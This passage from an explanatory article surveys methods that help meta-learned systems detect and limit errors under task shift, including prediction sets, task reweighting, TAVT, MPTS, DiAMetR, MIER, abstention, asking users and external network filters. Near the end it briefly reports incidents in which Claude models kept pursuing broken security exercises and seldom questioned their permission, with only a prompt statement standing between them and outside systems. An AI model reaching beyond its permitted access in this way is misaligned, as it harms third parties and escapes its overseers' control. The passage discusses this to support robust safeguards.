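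Simply monitoring the network's confidence in its answers detected as many harmful shifts as the better version of CALD. In these tests, the network was often less sure of its answers on unfamiliar rows. This differs from the slot machine example, where confidence in the task was misleading.

CALD's main limitation is that it can't detect a change in the rule connecting rows to their labels if the rows themselves look the same as before, because it isn't given labels for the new rows. Nguyen and colleagues place such changes outside its scope.

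### Sets of answers with guarantees

A predictor can also indicate uncertainty by returning a set of possible answers instead of one. *Conformal prediction* does this and guarantees that the set contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It scores how well each possible label fits an input, uses labelled calibration data to choose a cut-off, and returns the labels that score above it. A large set indicates that the evidence is ambiguous.

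Conformal prediction sets can become uselessly large when a new task has only a few examples. *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2021) makes them smaller by calibrating on many related tasks. But the method guarantees coverage only on average over tasks, so it could reach 90% coverage across ten tasks even if the sets for one of them never contained the correct answer.

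Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Prediction Sets for Meta-Learning*, offer a guarantee that holds for most individual tasks. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". If $\hat\tau$ is the cut-off chosen from the calibration tasks, the guarantee is

$$\mathbb{P}\Big\{\,\mathbb{P}\big[\hat\tau \text{ gives error at most } \varepsilon \text{ on the new task}\big] \ge 1-\alpha\Big\} \;\ge\; 1-\delta$$

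The inner probability is over new tasks and the few examples used to adapt to each, and the outer one is over the calibration data. If all three parameters are 0.1, calibration has a 90% chance of producing a cut-off that works for at least 90% of new tasks, meaning that for each of those tasks the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time.

Calibrating the cut-off takes a lot of data. The method allows half of $\alpha$ for errors in calibrating each task and half for differences between tasks. Even if the cut-off worked on all $N$ calibration tasks, ruling out a failure rate above 5% with 90% confidence would require $0.95^N \le 0.1$, which means at least 45 tasks. By the same reasoning, each task needs at least 29 labelled examples.

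Both guarantees fail if the new task comes from a different distribution. The average guarantee assumes that the new task and the calibration tasks are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, and the PAC guarantee assumes independent draws from one distribution of tasks. Suppose a slot machine system outputs a set of levers that should include the better one. After three payouts on lever 1, the set containing only lever 1 is right 98.5% of the time on L and R machines. On machines where lever 1 pays 60% of the time and lever 2 pays 90%, three straight payouts on lever 1 happen about 22% of the time, and the same set is then always wrong. The set is as small as it can be, so its size doesn't reveal the error.

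## Limiting the damage

An alarm prevents harm only if it triggers a response, and some mistakes never set one off. Engineers can also change what the system trains on, or impose limits that apply regardless of which task the system infers. Each safeguard has a drawback, often lower performance on tasks the system would have identified correctly without it.

### Changing the mix of training tasks

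Suppose the training set had 900 L machines and 100 R machines, but both kinds will appear equally often in use. If the engineers know this, they can multiply the training loss on each task by its frequency in use divided by its frequency in training, which statisticians call *importance weighting*. Each L machine then counts for 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each R machine for 0.5/0.1, or 5. A system trained this way starts by treating the two kinds as equally likely.

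Weighting makes training noisier, because 100 machines now carry half the total weight. A standard measure of effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, gives 360 here, so the 1,000 machines provide about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones. Weighting also can't add a task that was missing from training, such as a machine that pays 60% on one lever and 90% on the other.

One way to get missing tasks is to invent them. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Aware Virtual Training*, train an agent partly on imagined tasks, which their method, TAVT, builds from real ones:

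1. An encoder turns each training task into a vector. Training makes the distance between two vectors match how much the tasks differ in their rewards and next states.
2. The program mixes the vectors of several training tasks into a new one, $z^\alpha = \sum_i \alpha_i z_i$, with weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1.
3. A decoder takes real states and actions and predicts the rewards and next states that the imagined task would give.
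4. The encoder reads this imagined data. A penalty applies if the vector it produces differs from $z^\alpha$, and a second network pushes the decoder to make its data look real.
5. The policy trains on real and imagined tasks together.

The new task lies between the old ones if all the weights are positive, and beyond them if any are negative. For example, suppose two cheetah tasks have goal speeds of 1 and 2, and their vectors are spaced in proportion to those speeds. Weights between −0.5 and 1.5 then give imagined goal speeds from 0.5 to 2.5.

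Kim and colleagues tested TAVT with a robot arm that had to reach a target point or push an object to it. In the harder versions, the training goals lay in an inner region and the test goals outside it. The table gives success rates averaged over five training runs. LDM is an earlier method that also trains on mixed tasks but generates only their rewards.

| Method | Reach, familiar range | Reach, outside the range | Push, familiar range | Push, outside the range |
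|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 97% | 48% | 94% | 55% |
| RL² | 95% | 73% | 98% | 38% |
| VariBAD | 73% | 82% | 88% | 65% |
| LDM | 76% | 79% | 83% | 72% |
| PEARL | 48% | 48% | 61% | 55% |
| TAVT | 98% | 99% | 98% | 92% |

TAVT's performance barely dropped outside the training range, and this improvement didn't reduce its success on familiar goals. LDM also trains on imagined tasks but did only about as well as VariBAD, the method it builds on, so imagined tasks alone don't explain TAVT's result. In a separate test on two walking and running problems, removing any of TAVT's main parts reduced its performance.

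Errors in the imagined next states made the agent overestimate how much reward its actions would bring. Kim and colleagues corrected this by blending each imagined next state with the real one from the training task, and a blend with 10% of the imagined state worked best. The agent therefore practised mostly on the physics of real training tasks, even when its task vector described an imagined task.

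Mixing can only extend a training family along the ways its tasks already differ. The payout rates of the two levers add up to 1 on both L and R machines, so they add up to 1 on every mixture of the two, however extreme the weights. Mixing would therefore never produce the 60% and 90% machine, whose rates add up to 1.5.

### Training for the hardest tasks

Ordinary meta-training minimises the average loss, so the trained system may do badly on a rare task in order to do slightly better on a common one. Suppose nine machines in ten are L machines and the player gets only one pull. A player trained for the best average always pulls lever 1, which earns 0.8 coins on an L machine, 0.2 on an R machine and 0.74 on average. A player trained to do as well as possible on its worst task picks a lever at random, which earns 0.5 on either machine. Picking at random raises the worst result by 0.3 coins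 but lowers the average by 0.24.

A common compromise is to train on *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average result over the hardest share of tasks, such as the hardest 10%. The usual method tests the system on twice as many tasks as it needs and trains on the harder half, so much of the computation goes into tasks it discards.

*Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the trial runs with a forecast. Its method, MPTS, trains a small separate network on the settings and losses of earlier tasks to predict the loss on a large pool of candidate tasks. The program then picks those whose predicted loss is high or very uncertain. The forecasts only have to rank the tasks roughly. On a sine-wave fitting problem, their correlation with the true losses stayed between 0.4 and 0.8. MPTS added 14% to the running time of ordinary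 training on that problem, while the usual method added 70%.

In five simulated robot problems, MPTS also earned a reward over 20% better on the hardest 10% of test tasks than training for the average did, and its average reward across all tasks was similar. The percentage is a rough guide, because some of these rewards are negative and the zero point is arbitrary. The usual method had a lower average reward on three of the five problems.

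Concentrating on hard tasks can also make results worse. In a spacecraft-landing game with varying engine strength, the usual method did worse than average-case training even on the hardest tasks, where it was meant to help. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens when training keeps picking unsolvable tasks. MPTS avoided the problem by also picking tasks whose difficulty was uncertain, but it too concentrated too narrowly when it chose from a pool eight times the size of the training batch. When the engine strength went outside the trained range, all the methods did poorly on the hardest settings, though MPTS did best.

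To make its forecasts, MPTS needs a numerical description of each training task, such as the engine strength. It also chooses only among tasks the engineers can already generate. Like importance weighting, it changes how much the system learns about rare tasks in the family without adding new tasks.

### DiAMetR: several levels of caution

The right range of training tasks depends on how much the tasks in use will differ from them, which engineers seldom know. Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, propose training for several degrees of difference and choosing among them later. They want to prevent a failure of exploration. A robot trained to find hidden targets within a certain distance learns to search that area efficiently. If a target lies just beyond that area, the robot may never go there, and because it earns a reward only near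 the target, it gets no evidence that it is searching in the wrong place.

A simplified problem that they analyse shows why. The agent searches at random until an episode ends at the goal, and from then on it returns there. The average number of episodes it needs is 1 divided by the chance that any one episode ends on the right square. Suppose there are 100 squares, and 99% of the training goals are among the inner 50. The search with the lowest average in training visits each square in proportion to the square root of how often it holds the goal:

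| Search suited to | Episodes to find an inner goal | Episodes to find an outer goal | Average with the training mix | Average with goals spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training mix | 55 | 547 | 60 | 301 |
| Goals spread evenly | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If training had included no outer goals, the best search would never visit the outer squares, so the agent would never find a goal there. But an agent that prepares for outer goals that never appear needs 100 episodes instead of 60.

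For a given level of caution $\epsilon$, Ajay and colleagues look for the policy that solves

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{T\sim q}\big[\mathrm{Regret}(\pi, T)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad D(p\,\|\,q)\le\epsilon$$

Here $p$ is the training distribution, $q$ is another distribution of tasks, and $D$ measures how far apart they are. *Regret* is the reward that the best policy for a task would earn minus what the agent earns while adapting. The policy must do well under the worst distribution within distance $\epsilon$. Their method, DiAMetR, works like this:

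1. It trains an ordinary agent of the RL² type on the training tasks, which corresponds to $\epsilon = 0$, and stores the data.
2. It trains a model on the data that turns a task vector into a reward rule or a rule for how the world moves. The training tasks correspond to a standard bell curve over these vectors.
3. For each larger $\epsilon$, it trains another policy against an adversary. The adversary shifts the bell curve towards tasks that the policy handles badly, and a penalty keeps the shift within $\epsilon$.
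4. In use, it treats the finished policies as the levers of a slot machine. It picks one by Thompson sampling, runs it on a task, records the reward and picks again, so it gradually settles on the policy that earns most.

An adversary that used regret would not focus on unsolvable tasks, because even the best policy earns little on them. The working version of DiAMetR uses reward instead, so its adversary can still focus on these tasks.

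The tests included a four-legged robot searching for a target, a robot arm searching for an object, another arm pushing a block, and a problem in which the wind varied. In one set of tests with the four-legged robot, training targets lay up to 0.5 units from the centre, and test targets lay in bands out to 0.7. DiAMetR matched or outperformed RL², VariBAD and HyperX, a related method designed for exploration, including on the training range. Its performance fell as the targets moved further out, but more slowly than that of the other methods, so its lead grew. Choosing among the policies worked better than committing in advance to a medium level of caution, and the most cautious policy did poorly when the shift was small.

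The comparison was fair in that the rival methods could train on the new tasks for as long as DiAMetR took to choose. But choosing took 250 rounds, which for the four-legged robot is 500 episodes, or 100,000 steps. Each round used a task from the same shifted distribution, so the method suits a robot that will face many similar tasks in a new place but would not help one that gets a single attempt at a strange task.

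The adversary is also limited to tasks that its model can generate. Ajay and colleagues designed that model around the fact that every task rewards the agent near a single point. DiAMetR did worse on the test tasks when it used a general-purpose model instead. The designers therefore had to know in what way the new tasks would differ from the old ones, though not by how much.

### Actions that reveal the task

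A system in use can often identify its task faster by choosing actions that provide evidence about it. Wang, Zhou and He (2020), in *Learning Context-aware Task Reasoning for Efficient Meta-reinforcement Learning*, train two policies, an explorer that collects this evidence and an actor that earns the task's reward. The explorer receives an artificial reward for varied behaviour and for experiences that reveal more about the task. In a new task, the explorer uses posterior sampling, as PEARL does, until its allowance for exploration runs out, and then the actor takes over.

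Using a separate policy for exploration avoids training one policy for conflicting aims. Wang, Zhou and He report training up to 400 times more efficient than in earlier work and final performance up to 300% better, though typical gains were smaller. The drawback is that the agent forgoes reward while the exploration policy is acting.

Exploration of this kind gathers evidence to distinguish between the tasks the system was trained on. Both levers are equally informative on L and R machines, so an explorer trained on those machines has no reason to try the lever that seems worse, even though it needs to try that lever on the 60% and 90% machine.

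Engineers could make the system pull lever 2 some of the time while it favours L. The earlier drift calculation implies that the evidence still moves towards L unless at least 20% of the pulls go to lever 2. On a real L machine, that much exploration loses an average of 0.12 coins per pull. The threshold varies between machines, and is 43% if lever 1 pays out 80% of the time and lever 2 pays out 90%. Even if the system explores enough to switch to R, which recommends the better lever, R is also the wrong task, so the system still has a false belief about what the levers pay.

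A system with better hypotheses could learn from the same evidence that lever 2 pays out more often. With 5% exploration, a typical record of 200 pulls has 114 payouts from 190 pulls of lever 1 and nine payouts from ten pulls of lever 2. A system that considers only L and R puts the odds of L over R at $4^{30}$, about a billion billion to one. A system that estimates each lever's payout rate from that lever's results gets 0.6 for lever 1 and 0.9 for lever 2, a gap of about three times its standard error.

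A system that estimates the levers separately earns less on ordinary machines, because a payout on lever 1 no longer gives it any information about lever 2. It has to keep trying both, and 5% exploration costs it 0.03 coins per pull on an L machine. Engineers can instead keep the list of known tasks and add a catch-all hypothesis, with a prior of one in a thousand, that each lever may pay at any rate. After the same 200 pulls, this hypothesis would be more than a billion times as probable as L. On a real L machine, such a small prior would hardly affect the system's early choices.

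### Falling back after an alarm

When one of the alarms from the previous section goes off, the system can stop relying on its task estimate and learn from the new data in a slower, more general way. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* (Mendonca, Geng and colleagues, 2020) introduces an agent, MIER, that can do this. Its task estimate is a short vector that helps a model predict rewards and next states. MIER finds this vector by gradient descent, the same way MAML adapts its weights. An encoder's output isn't guaranteed to be accurate for an unfamiliar context, but gradient descent keeps improving the fit to the new data even if the task was never in the training family.

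The resulting vector may still be one that the policy has never met, so a good model doesn't guarantee good behaviour. MIER therefore retrains the policy too:

1. It collects 200 to 400 steps of data in the new task and fits the model to 80% of them. In some problems it goes on to adjust all of the model's weights.
2. It checks the model on the remaining 20%, and continues only if the error is below a threshold.
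3. It takes stored experience from the training tasks and relabels it, replacing the old rewards, and where necessary the old next states, with those the model predicts for the new task.
4. It trains the policy on this relabelled data with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Relabelling gives the policy far more training data than a few hundred real steps could. The model predicts only one step ahead from a real state, so its errors do not accumulate over a long simulated run.

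In one test, Mendonca and colleagues trained simulated cheetahs to run at goal speeds from 0 to 1.5 metres per second, then tested them at 2.5 to 3. MIER did better than all the earlier methods in the comparison, and better than a version of itself without relabelling. It also did best when the researchers reversed the control of a joint that had always worked normally in training. All methods did worse as the tasks moved further from the training range, and each result comes from three training runs. MIER has to train during use, and the agent still needs something safe to do in the meantime. The researchers also ran the whole procedure on tasks they knew to be unfamiliar, so the tests don't measure the harm done when a familiar task is mistaken for an unfamiliar one.

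To estimate that cost for the slot machine, suppose that after an alarm the system ignores L and R, pulls each lever 20 times and then stays with the one that paid more often. If lever 1 pays 60% of the time and lever 2 pays 90%, the system picks lever 2 about 99% of the time. It then earns 0.3 more coins per pull, on average, than if it had stayed on lever 1. If the machine is actually an L, the 20 pulls of lever 2 lose 12 coins on average. With the alarm that goes off on 2.7% of L machines, the average loss is about 0.3 coins per L machine.

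A simpler response is to use a cautious default, meaning a policy that performs acceptably on every task the system might be facing. Picking levers at random earns 0.5 coins per pull on both L and R machines, and 0.75 on the new one. How well a default can perform depends on the tasks. If a cart's motor may run backwards, for example, the only safe default is to stand still. In the benchmark by Benad and colleagues, a single policy was enough where tasks overlapped, but not where some tasks reversed the controls.

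Standing still is a form of *abstention*, or declining to act. Suppose each pull costs 0.6 coins, so that a player gains an average of 0.2 coins per pull if the favoured task is the true one and loses 0.4 if it is not. Playing for immediate profit makes sense only if the favoured task has a probability above two thirds. This rule protects a player who knows that it is unsure. But on the 60% and 90% machine, a player who is nearly certain of L keeps playing lever 1, expecting a profit of 0.2 coins per pull, and only breaks even. The system should therefore decide whether to abstain based on an alarm as well as its own confidence.

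The system also needs a working way to stop. In Anthropic's replays, when the research model had a command for ending a broken exercise and was promised no penalty, it always used the command. The early Opus 4.6 model tried to abandon its exercise, but the command failed, and it went back to looking for a way to finish.

### Asking the user

If a person knows what the task is, asking may be cheaper than experimenting. On the slot machine, the value of an answer is the reward that the player would otherwise lose while finding out:

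| Pulls left, with no evidence yet | Value of being told whether the machine is L or R |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 coins |
| 10 | 0.79 coins |
| No limit | 0.83 coins |

The value of asking hardly rises after ten pulls, because by then the results have usually shown which lever is right. If the user would give up more than 0.83 coins to avoid the question, the system should never ask. Asking is worth much more when a mistake is permanent. If the first pull of the wrong lever also broke the machine and cost the player 100 coins, the answer would be worth over 50 coins, because half of all first guesses are wrong.

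A wrongly confident system underestimates the value of asking. After three payouts on lever 1, the player gives R a probability of 1.5%, so it estimates that being told the answer before one more pull is worth less than a hundredth of a coin. Similarly, in the 2026 incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 seldom questioned whether it had permission until researchers pressed it. A fixed rule to ask before certain actions, such as entering any system not named in the task, applies however confident the model is.

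The wording of the question also matters. If the system asks whether the 60% and 90% machine is an L or an R, even a user who knows the machine perfectly can't answer correctly, because it is neither. The system would get a useful answer by asking which lever pays more. If the only options are the tasks on the system's list, the user can't indicate that the list is incomplete, so the options should include "neither".

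Asking too many questions is also a failure. Gopher's question "What's 6?" was unnecessary because the prompt already contained the answer. Users who get many such questions may start approving everything without reading it, including the important questions.

### Limits outside the system

All of these safeguards depend at some point on the system's own learning or judgement, except fixed rules that something outside the system enforces. A network filter that allows connections only to the machines in an exercise blocks an attack on a stranger's website whether the model thinks the website is simulated, thinks it has permission or doesn't care. If a limit confines the system to a set of permitted actions, the worst possible loss is that of the worst permitted action in the real task, regardless of which task the system infers.

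On the machine where each pull costs 0.6 coins, the casino could end the game as soon as a player is three coins down. A player who is certain of the wrong task would then lose at most 3.6 coins, counting the last pull. Without the rule, it would lose 0.4 coins per pull for as long as it played. Bad luck would also end the game for some players who are right about the task, but for no more than about one in 300, however long they play. A tighter limit would save more coins when players are wrong about the task, but it would also stop more players who are right.

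Limits interfere more with useful work when useful and harmful actions look alike from the outside. A robot limited to 2 metres per second will do less damage if it mistakes its goal speed, but it will be 0.5 metres per second too slow at every step when the goal is 2.5. Cutting a security exercise off from the internet prevents it from testing anything that needs the internet. Someone also has to decide in advance which actions to forbid, and may not foresee the unfamiliar task either.

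A limit must also actually be in place. In the incidents that Anthropic first described, the only barrier left was the prompt's statement that there was no internet access. A working filter would have stopped the models whatever they believed, but the statement could only affect their beliefs, and it misled them. Engineers can check that the filter works by trying to reach a forbidden address before the exercise begins.
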